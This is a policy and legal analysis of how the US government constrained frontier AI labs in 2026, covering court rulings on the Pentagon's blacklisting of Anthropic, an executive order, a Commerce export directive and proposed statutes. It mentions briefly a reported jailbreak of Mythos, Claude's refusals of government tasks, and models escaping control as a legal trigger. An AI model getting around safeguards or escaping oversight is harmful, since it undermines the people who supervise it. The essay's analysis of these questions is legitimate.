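American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed what followed, largely from the government's own files, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let military users analyze foreign intelligence and even carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

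That fall the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't anticipated when they wrote existing law.

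At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second implies that the military needs it.

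Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added a boycott that barred any company doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the boycott would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll.

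The written justification came afterwards, on March 2, when an under secretary, Emil Michael, produced a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. On March 4 he emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a deal. By the time Lin ruled, government lawyers had backed away from the memo's main claim, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not reach a model already running on Pentagon systems.

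### Two statutes and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. Judge Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, less than four weeks after Hegseth's announcement. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had not given the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that the designation didn't meet the terms of the first procurement law.

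The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the second law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, two of three judges upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that it would work when needed. Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and thought it proved little. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

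The judges disagreed about the facts, but the wording of the laws probably mattered too. The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which governed the Washington case, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. It is hard to call a San Francisco company an adversary because it wants two limits in a contract, but the company fits "any person" much more easily. A judge who reads "otherwise manipulate" broadly can then include training a model to refuse some orders. The 2018 Act also lets officials act first and notify the company later if they find the need urgent.

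Both rulings stand for now, so the law has limited the blacklisting but not undone it. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, but it can't stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere. The civilian agencies that carried out Trump's ban can't enforce it. These limits are worth a great deal to Anthropic, which told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

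Neither case is over. The government's appeal against Lin's provisional order was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 for a rehearing, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

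The D.C. Circuit had already shown caution in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to avoiding "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict than to one company's financial loss. A realist would expect roughly this of judges in wartime, although Lin didn't act this way when ruling on the same dispute.

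### Mythos and the order Trump shelved

During the legal dispute, Anthropic gave officials a more concrete reason to worry about its models. On April 7 it announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic at first offered it only for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. No official had ordered this restriction. The company briefed several agencies beforehand and later gave government users access. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were soon using Mythos, less than two months after Trump said the government would never do business with Anthropic again.

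The White House then drafted an executive order on advanced models. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Trump was not keen on the draft, and on May 21 he called off the signing, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that he did so after David Sacks got involved. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still advised the president.

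In the negotiations that followed, Sacks got the review cut to 30 days, kept it voluntary although some of the others wanted it mandatory, and confined it to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser to the president, also pushed for a sentence ruling out licensing.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the shorter version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under it, the NSA director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

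The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which comes before the public release. A company that followed every step could therefore wait much longer than a month to reach ordinary customers.

Under the order, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer can therefore stay out of the scheme, but one that joins has no claim under the order if the review takes too long.

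Civilian agencies have a smaller role in the framework than safety advocates would like. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security design it with the NSA, whose director sets the threshold. The Commerce Department, whose testing office had the most experience with frontier models, is only consulted, through its standards institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and relied on existing budgets, and that a voluntary review has gaps if major developers don't take part.

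On June 5 Trump also signed a national security memorandum directing the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. So the agency that decides which models are dangerous is also one of their most eager customers. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, and its proceedings were about as hard for outsiders to inspect as this agency's are.

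### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released two new models in early June 2026, Mythos 5 and a public version called Fable 5. On June 2, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing scheme. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need a license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality on that scale, so it switched both models off for everybody.

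Axios' *Scoop* gives the administration's explanation. Another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, meaning it could get around the model's safeguards against misuse. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, failed to persuade it, and sent the letter. One official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

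In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took questions from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He told members that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and that the department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is responsible for them.

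Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but a letter like Lutnick's doesn't require their approval. This lets the Commerce Department act quickly, which is an advantage if hackers are about to exploit a flaw. But it also meant that one department could take a product off the market worldwide without convincing anyone else in the government that the danger justified it.

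After about two and a half weeks of negotiation, the bureau had partly reversed the order. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and Mythos became available again to a limited set of users.

### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control technology with both civilian and military uses. The bureau's rules allow it to send a company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department uses such letters fairly regularly, for example to stop American firms from selling chips or chipmaking machines to specific Chinese buyers. Applying one to every foreigner was unprecedented. Bloomberg Law's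 *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls the attempt to make export law cover the mere use of a model unprecedented.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two main reasons lawyers doubt the directive. One is that the directive doesn't match a regulation Lutnick cited, which covers military-intelligence users from a list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. His letter also covered civilians in unlisted countries such as Canada, and it didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. He also cited a provision of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technology, which looks like a closer fit.

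The more basic doubt is whether anyone had exported anything. Customers type a request and get back an answer from a computer that runs the model. They never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. If Anthropic sent the weights to a customer in Brazil, that would plainly be an export.

To apply export controls to foreigners inside the United States, the government needs the concept of a "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person. If an engineer in Ohio shows a French colleague the controlled design of a missile part, the law treats this as an export to France, although nothing has left Ohio. The bureau's past positions make it hard to argue that a model is released to the French engineer when it answers her questions. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release if it doesn't reveal the technology itself,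 and it has treated cloud computing as a service that its rules don't cover.

The Commerce Department would probably answer that distillation lets foreign labs copy some of a model's abilities from its replies, so access gradually gives the technology away. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code, which people write, from its object code, which machines run. The deemed-export rules exclude object code anyway. If that laborious process doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with Fable one. The comparison is good but perhaps a little generous to Anthropic, because Chinese developers have already used distillation at scale and a judge may see it as more than a theoretical risk.

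Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument for the government. A single answer, such as instructions for making a restricted weapon part, might itself be controlled technology, and the model certainly releases its answers to the user. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and mentioned no particular answers.

Officials would also have had a stronger legal basis if model weights were on the department's list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have put them there, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 because it thought the rule burdened American companies. Thirteen months later, the administration had to stretch a different rule. Winter and Bullock argue that governments without prepared tools use blunt ones in an emergency, and this case is a clear example.

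Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated, but one of its customers, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. Legion said the shutdown had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued that the directive went beyond what the 2018 Act permits. The department began to relent within days of the filing. No court appears to have ruled on the directive itself, so officials could probably send a similar letter again.

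### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, received a request rather than an order. On June 26, two weeks after Lutnick's letter, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead.

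The wait for that approval lasted 12 days, which was shorter than the order's own 30 days and about an eighth of a 93-day lead over China. No rule fixed the length of the wait, and that is more troubling than the length itself, because OpenAI's customers could not know in June whether they would wait 12 days or 90.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the year's measures together amount to a licensing regime in which the government sets the standard, has a say in who gets a model early, and decides when the public may have it. The article adds that because the rules are secret, officials could give one party's campaign early access before an election without outsiders knowing.

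Kessler supplied the best evidence for this charge. Representative Ami Bera asked him how the government could ensure that the next lab came forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the pathway in the June order. Because officials enforce the scheme with this threat, it is voluntary in name only.

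Still, a true license would make it illegal to release a model without permission. Here a developer may release the model, and the government must then find a law that lets it object, which a company with good lawyers could challenge. The charge also rests mainly on what happened to two companies within a single month. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the center's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished. He added that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

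### What drove events

Rivalry with China did surprisingly little to bring about these controls. Fear of what Mythos could do to computer networks prompted the executive order, and a reported jailbreak prompted the June 12 directive. The Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled over who decides how the military uses a product. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and Lin found that Hegseth and Trump had wanted to make an example of a critic.

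In the summer of 2026, the people who talked most about beating China were trying to keep the state out of frontier AI. Trump gave competitiveness as his reason for shelving the 90-day draft. Sacks won a shorter review and later attacked the delays to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as a departure from the strategy for winning the race.

This fits poorly with the claim that rivalry produces state control. In the override model, leaders who care more about prevailing remove rules that slow the country down. The May cancellation matches that model well, except that the rule Trump cancelled did not exist yet. But within a month the same administration slowed two of the country's leading labs, although no law required it to.

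Realists can reasonably reply that Lutnick's letter shut out foreigners, and that the regulation he cited concerns the military intelligence services of countries like China and Russia. The Brennan Center describes the worry behind it as foreign adversaries exploiting a loophole. On this reading, rivalry makes leaders want American models released quickly but also kept from the rival. These aims conflict whenever a company sells the same model to everyone.

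That explanation is probably right but incomplete, because it relies mainly on the jailbreak. The official who spoke to Axios said the lockdown would last until the government had strengthened its own systems. Stronger defenses help against any attacker, including a criminal gang in a country with no AI industry, but they do nothing to stop China from catching up. If the aim had been to protect the American lead, a few weeks of better network security would have been a strange condition for lifting the order.

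The blacklisting fits the realist account even less well. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and then ordered the military to stop using it within six months. A government that put military power first would presumably have signed the contract and kept the model. A realist could answer that no army can rely on a supplier whose product might refuse an order, and the D.C. Circuit accepted roughly that argument. But the limits on Claude covered only two uses, and the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under them for more than a year.

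Hegseth's announcement also shows how loosely officials can apply the language of survival. He and Trump spoke of American lives at risk and no time for the usual procedures, but the adversary they named was an American company. In securitization theory, this was a securitizing move, and the judges were part of its audience. Lin rejected it, writing that an "empty invocation of national security" doesn't entitle the government to punish its critics. Two judges in Washington accepted a narrower version. At least in California, then, civilian law restrained the move, as its advocates hope it will, but the laws involved had nothing to do with frontier AI.

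### Would a statute have changed any of this?

The table shows how the invented Model Testing Act would have applied to the steps security officials took in 2026 if Congress had passed it in 2025. The Act provides for civilian testing before release, a ninety-day limit on emergency orders and a right to sue.

| Step in 2026 | What the Act would have changed | Effect on state control |
|---|---|---|
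| Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic | Nothing, because procurement law governs what the military buys | None |
| Limited release of Mythos | Civilian testers would have had a right to see the model first | Little, since Anthropic restricted it by choice |
| Executive Order 14409 | A civilian office would already have been testing models when the NSA got its role | Limited |
| June 12 directive | The president would have had an emergency power with a time limit and a route to court | Limited, if Trump had used that power |
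| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI could have pointed to a procedure in law | Perhaps prevented |
| August framework | The main rules would have been public | Secrecy mostly prevented |

The Act would have made the most difference in June. Just Security concludes that without broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have had no option but to issue private, one-off directives. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts." Under the Act, the president could have withheld Fable 5 openly, and Anthropic could have asked a judge to decide whether the jailbreak was as serious as officials thought. Customers would still have lost the model that week, so the Act would have changed how the state intervened much more than whether it intervened.

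Members of Congress seemed to want something similar. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look more closely at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security."

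There is a good case that he is right about this much, and that the Act would have changed little. Its emergency clause would have added one more power to those officials already had. In four months, they threatened to use the Defense Production Act, applied two procurement laws and stretched the export rules. If a new statute had required them to give reasons to a judge, they could have sent the same letter without using that statute, unless Congress had also blocked that option.

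Putting civilians in charge wouldn't have helped much either, because the decision already belonged to the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. According to Kessler, the department's civilian testing office makes such assessments, and Anthropic had an agreement with that office to test models before release. The department still locked down Fable 5 soon after its launch, because an outside company said it had found a way around the safeguards. Pre-release testing may miss such workarounds however long it lasts, since far more people attack a model once it is public.

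Informal pressure is harder still to legislate against. OpenAI had received no order and broken no rule when it agreed to a request from an administration that had just blacklisted a competitor and then shut off that competitor's best products. A right to launch on a certain date helps a company less if it is afraid to use it. A fixed review might even have delayed OpenAI longer, since it waited only twelve days and the Act could easily have allowed thirty. The ninety-day limit, the Act's main protection against a permanent takeover, would never have mattered, because officials began to loosen the year's harshest restriction in under three weeks.

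The year's lawsuits suggest that some statutes are harder to get around than others, and the weak point of this argument is that it treats them all alike. Congress required Hegseth to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify congressional committees before he could use the law at issue in Lin's case. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors, and its files didn't show which milder measures it had considered. Lin counted both failings against it. The 2018 Act has similar requirements, and the Pentagon won the case under that law, but only after defending its reasons before three judges.

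Lutnick's letter came with no such list. He didn't have to tell Congress anything or consider a milder measure, such as asking Anthropic to fix the flaw within a week or block suspicious accounts. The government has still not had to show a court why a jailbreak in one company's models justified cutting off every foreigner, when Anthropic said other companies' models had the same weakness.

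## What kind of civilian rule would survive a national security emergency?

In 2026, officials stretched other laws to make up for the lack of a frontier AI law. They could get around a new civilian rule the same way, so it has the best chance of lasting if it names who may stop a model and closes the other legal routes to stopping one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came closest to such a rule. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan took it from their larger draft and introduced it on July 23, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

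### Who may stop a model, and on what evidence

Section 8 of the bill lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model, including its use inside the company, if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a present or impending risk of a disaster on the scale set in their earlier draft. The model must also have given someone help with a weapon, done serious harm without human oversight, or escaped control. The secretary must give the facts and reasons for a final order in writing.

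The bill also makes Section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a frontier model on those grounds. An order that relied on another law would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. A president who repeated the June 2026 directive because a model seemed dangerous would therefore be acting in Justice Jackson's weakest category of presidential power. The clause comes close to preventing improvised safety shutdowns.

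The clause does much less about the emergency that realists have in mind. A president who believes China is about to win would want the best American model for the military, and ordering a company to hand over a copy doesn't restrict what the company does. She could also end public access to stop Chinese labs from learning from the model's answers, but that concern falls outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Congress could extend the clause to every restriction that officials justify by national security, but many members would hesitate to limit a president that much.

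A stricter rule about evidence would require a second office to agree before the government restricts a model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, review models, and that the department's export bureau restrict one only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger enforcement.

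A president can get around a required finding by replacing an official who refuses to make it. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill's under secretary would have no fixed term, no Senate confirmation and no appropriated money. It adds that the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026, so Congress could no longer give the under secretary the job security it gave the atomic energy commissioners in 1946. A required finding might still delay an override by the days or weeks it takes to find a willing replacement, and the dismissal would warn Congress that something was wrong.

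### Reasons, expiry dates and courts

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to publish every final order and send Congress a copy of any order within three days. Publication can limit an override because outsiders can dispute the stated reason. A president could avoid most of this scrutiny by classifying the evidence, since the bill allows redactions for national security. The secretary would still have to describe and justify the redactions.

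The bill's expiry dates are weaker than they look. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most and a final order after 90, so together they could last 135 days, well beyond the 93-day American lead over China. The secretary could then keep renewing the final order for 90 days at a time by making a new finding each time. When the executive can extend a deadline by itself, the measure tends to continue. For more than four decades, for example, presidents kept renewing the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

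The invented Model Testing Act leaves renewal to Congress, so the order ends if Congress does nothing. Congress's difficulty in passing AI laws would then make it harder for the president to extend the order. This limits how long an override lasts, but a frightened Congress can move quickly. The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and the Senate passed it 98–1.

Court review is the bill's weakest part. A court could block a provisional order before a final one replaced it only in a challenge to the constitutionality of the section or of the secretary's authority. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, but the secretary would choose the hearing officer. The secretary would have to decide within thirty days of the request and justify the order.

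Commerce's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The whole shutdown would have fit within a provisional order, which requires neither the full written finding nor a technical assessment. If the bill had been law in June, officials who said they feared a catastrophe could legally have kept the models offline for longer. The bill would also have helped Anthropic, which complained that the June letter gave no specific details of the danger, because it requires an order to describe the danger and the conditions for ending the restriction.

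Congress could limit an override more by letting a judge hear a challenge from the first day. Early review would seldom prevent an override, because judges are reluctant to lift an order while officials say lives are at risk. A president could also make the review nearly worthless by withdrawing an order shortly before the judge ruled and issuing another on different facts.

### Evaluators and divided authority

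Independent evaluators can contradict a president, though they can't stop her. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers, roughly five companies, hire a licensed private organization to assess their models, including those used only internally, and report at least every six months. An evaluator that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary wouldn't have to act.

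The obvious way to bypass the evaluators is to classify the model and deny them clearances. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring that some evaluators be cleared in advance and guaranteed access during an emergency. They would then limit an override as civilian testers do under the Model Testing Act, by testing whether the model can do what the president's advisers expect of it.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology markup of OpenAI's proposals, Khan (2026) doubts that private evaluators are the best choice, because the companies would pay them and few qualified ones exist. Khan adds that with only about five frontier labs, the government could do the work itself, perhaps sooner and more independently. That is a good argument about independence from the companies, but in an emergency independence from the president matters more, and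 a government evaluator has less of that than a private one.

Splitting authority between civilian and intelligence agencies has a similar weakness. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department's standards institute, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI and publish them within six months. Under the June 2026 order, the National Security Agency sets the threshold alone and in secret, and the proposal would end that. Disagreements among agencies with different duties would also delay an override. But the agencies all answer to the president, who can end their disagreements at any time, much as Eisenhower did over custody of the bombs.

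Civilian bodies last longer when Congress creates them. *Congress moves at tech pace* compares the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up under an executive order in 2022, with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes under a statute. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved the cyber board by memo in January 2025, during its investigation of a Chinese break-in at American telephone companies. The transportation board has survived about sixty years of presidents from both parties. No president has had much reason to fear a crash investigation, though, so its record is weaker evidence of what would happen to a body that got in the way of a war effort.

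### Should Congress create the power at all?

People who agree that civilian institutions should be ready for an emergency still disagree about whether any of them should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI's June 2026 plan would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release but wouldn't let it block any. Khan notes that if CAISI missed the deadline, a developer could release its model without penalty, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Khan suggests briefly extending the deadline instead.

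OpenAI's plan keeps a government censor from deciding what a company can release to its customers, but in an emergency it would let civilian officials only write a report, not decide what to do. A president who wanted to stop a model would still have to stretch export law, and could now cite a government evaluation to justify it. Eight days later, Anthropic published the opposite proposal, a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

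Khan also worries that Congress could displace state AI laws in a day, while measuring loss of control and training assessors would take years. If the emergency came in between, the country would have neither the state rules nor a working federal one.

Winter and Bullock want the government to build its capacity now and regulate lightly until it knows more. They would spend almost without limit on expert staff, testing and secure information-sharing, and would write CAISI into law with a wider mandate. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. The omission seems wise after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, but the plan leaves existing emergency powers unchanged. Better-informed officials might have asked for a narrower restriction in June, but nothing in the plan would have required them to.

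Winter and Bullock also suggest that the law should let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This limit would be unusual because it would still work after a president had taken the model. The president could have the model retrained to get around it, but would need engineers willing to do so. The law would also have to overcome the D.C. Circuit's view that Claude's refusals gave the Pentagon a reason to exclude it.

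Dean Ball, the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, prefers private regulators. Winter and Bullock agree that private governance should matter at least as much as law, but point out that his plan still needs a competent government office to license the private bodies. Readers discussing his essay *Before Leviathan Wakes* on Hyperdimensional noted its suggestion of quasi-governmental bodies resembling the federal laboratories. One endorsed its warning about "national-security capture" and added that reviewing models before any catastrophe would encourage such capture. Another doubted that governments would do much until a catastrophe forced them to.

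Ball told 80,000 Hours, a podcast, that he worries about locking the country into a bad arrangement while trying to avoid one. That is a fair objection to permanent powers but a weaker one to powers that expire. Private regulators would keep expertise outside the state, which would make it harder for a president to claim that only her own officials understood the models, but they couldn't stop her from seizing a model. Ball's move to OpenAI, which he announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, gives him an interest in the outcome.

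Leicht wants to spread out the state's new power because he expects it to grow each time officials overreach, critics talk them down to something milder, and the milder version stays. He doubts that the NSA would openly forbid many releases if it saw models before release, but it could take longer over each evaluation. The small measures he proposes include protection for whistleblowers and a body that can investigate incidents but not regulate. He also calls the FRONTIER Act the best idea in this Congress, although it would create the stopping power that Winter and Bullock avoid. His small measures would do most against a gradual takeover, but few of them would constrain a president who acted within a week.

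### Guarding the laboratories

If a foreign government steals a model, rules about its release no longer matter much. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. Winter and Bullock give a reason that should appeal to safety advocates, which is that a lab can hold its model back until defenses are ready only if it can protect the model from theft.

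Better security would also weaken one of the main motives for an override. A president who shared Aschenbrenner's fear of Chinese theft might take over a lab just to secure it. If the lab were already secure, she would expect less benefit from a takeover (a lower Δp). Better security could therefore delay securitization, or even prevent the kind triggered by a theft.

The drawback of guards, vetting and clearances is that they give the security agencies a role inside the labs. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute already describes model releases as "national security events" in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an agency that took this view might go beyond protecting the weights. Winter and Bullock would have the government write voluntary standards and make them a condition of federal grants and contracts, as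 the Pentagon does with its suppliers' cybersecurity. This keeps the requirements open to public debate, but it offers little protection against a president who insists that no private lab is secure enough.

### Would a licensing office be a lever?

If a civilian office can block releases, security officials could take it over and use that power for their own purposes. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. Classified evidence might make such a takeover possible. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would make CAISI the gatekeeper partly because a government agency can more easily use classified information in its decisions, but a company would struggle to contest a refusal based on evidence it couldn't see.

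The usual reply is that officials will improvise controls anyway. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) lists five promising authorities, including the Defense Production Act, export controls and conditions on federal funding. In 2026 the administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act and did use export controls. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Anthropic got Fable 5 back only after agreeing to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Officials thus gained a say over later models even though there was no licensing office to take over.

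Rasser goes further, saying that the lack of an institution makes capture worse. The public still doesn't know whether anyone independent checked the jailbreak claim behind the June shutdown. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that even the administration didn't seem to know what a developer had to do to get approval.

This reply shows that withholding a new legal power won't keep officials from improvising one, but it doesn't show that adding one is harmless. Improvised powers have legal weaknesses that a company can attack. Lawfare examined three statutes that might support mandatory vetting and quickly dismissed two. A clear licensing power would remove that defense, although in practice the defense has protected companies less than lawyers hoped. Just Security predicted that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system without plausible statutory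 backing, but Commerce's legally doubtful letter kept two models offline for 18 days without a ruling.

A licensing office therefore seems worth the risk only if the law that creates it also removes the government's older powers. The FRONTIER Act does this for catastrophic risks. A law that gave CAISI a veto but left export controls and the Defense Production Act unchanged would mostly prove the James Madison Institute right.

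### A Chinese breakthrough under two regimes

Suppose that in 2028 American intelligence agencies report that a Chinese lab has automated its AI research and will overtake the United States within two months. The president wants a copy of the best American model for the military. She also wants to end public access to it, so that Chinese labs can't learn from its answers, and to skip safety tests on its successor. The report later turns out to be exaggerated, because the lab has automated only routine programming.

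The first regime is the voluntary framework of June 2026. The second is the Model Testing Act with three additions: the Act becomes the only way to restrict a model on any security ground, officials must publish their reasons, and independent evaluators hold security clearances.

| Event | Voluntary framework | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: the military wants a copy | It gets one, by request or under the Defense Production Act | The same |
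| Day 1: public access ends | A private letter citing export law, with no end date | A published order that lapses on day 90 |
| Week 2: the company objects | It could sue, but probably negotiates to protect its next release | It asks a judge to examine the evidence, and the judge probably leaves the order in place |
| Week 6: doubts arise about the report | They stay inside the agencies | Cleared evaluators can tell Congress |
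| Day 90 | Access returns when officials agree to it | Access returns unless Congress votes to renew |
| The successor skips its tests | Nobody has broken a rule | The president has broken the law, but the company has no reason to sue |

For the first month, the two regimes would look much the same to the company's customers and to Beijing. In both, the military would have its copy, the public would have lost the model, and no judge would have intervened. The statute would begin to matter once people doubted the report, because someone outside the president's circle could then see the evidence and the date on which the president needed votes would be approaching.

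If the report were true, Congress would probably renew the order, and the outcomes would hardly differ on day 91 either. The statute would therefore help mostly in false alarms, which are common enough to matter, as the missile gap showed. In a minor false alarm, it could even do harm. Officials ended the June 2026 shutdown after 18 days though no deadline required it, and a ninety-day legal limit might encourage them to keep an order in place for the full ninety days.

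A president could still defy the statute by keeping the model offline on day 91. No court would enforce her order, so she would need the company to obey it, which it might do to protect its government contracts. Under the voluntary framework, she could keep the model offline without defying a statute.

The skipped tests are the hardest part to fix, because the president and the company both want to skip them. A partial fix could borrow from the FRONTIER Act, which lets state attorneys general who opt in sue a developer for up to $1 million a day if it evades its outside assessments. If Congress applied the same rule to safety tests, a president's promise not to enforce them wouldn't fully protect the company. But the bill stops a state from suing while the federal government has its own case against the same company over the same violations, so the Justice Department could block state suits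 by filing first and then moving slowly.
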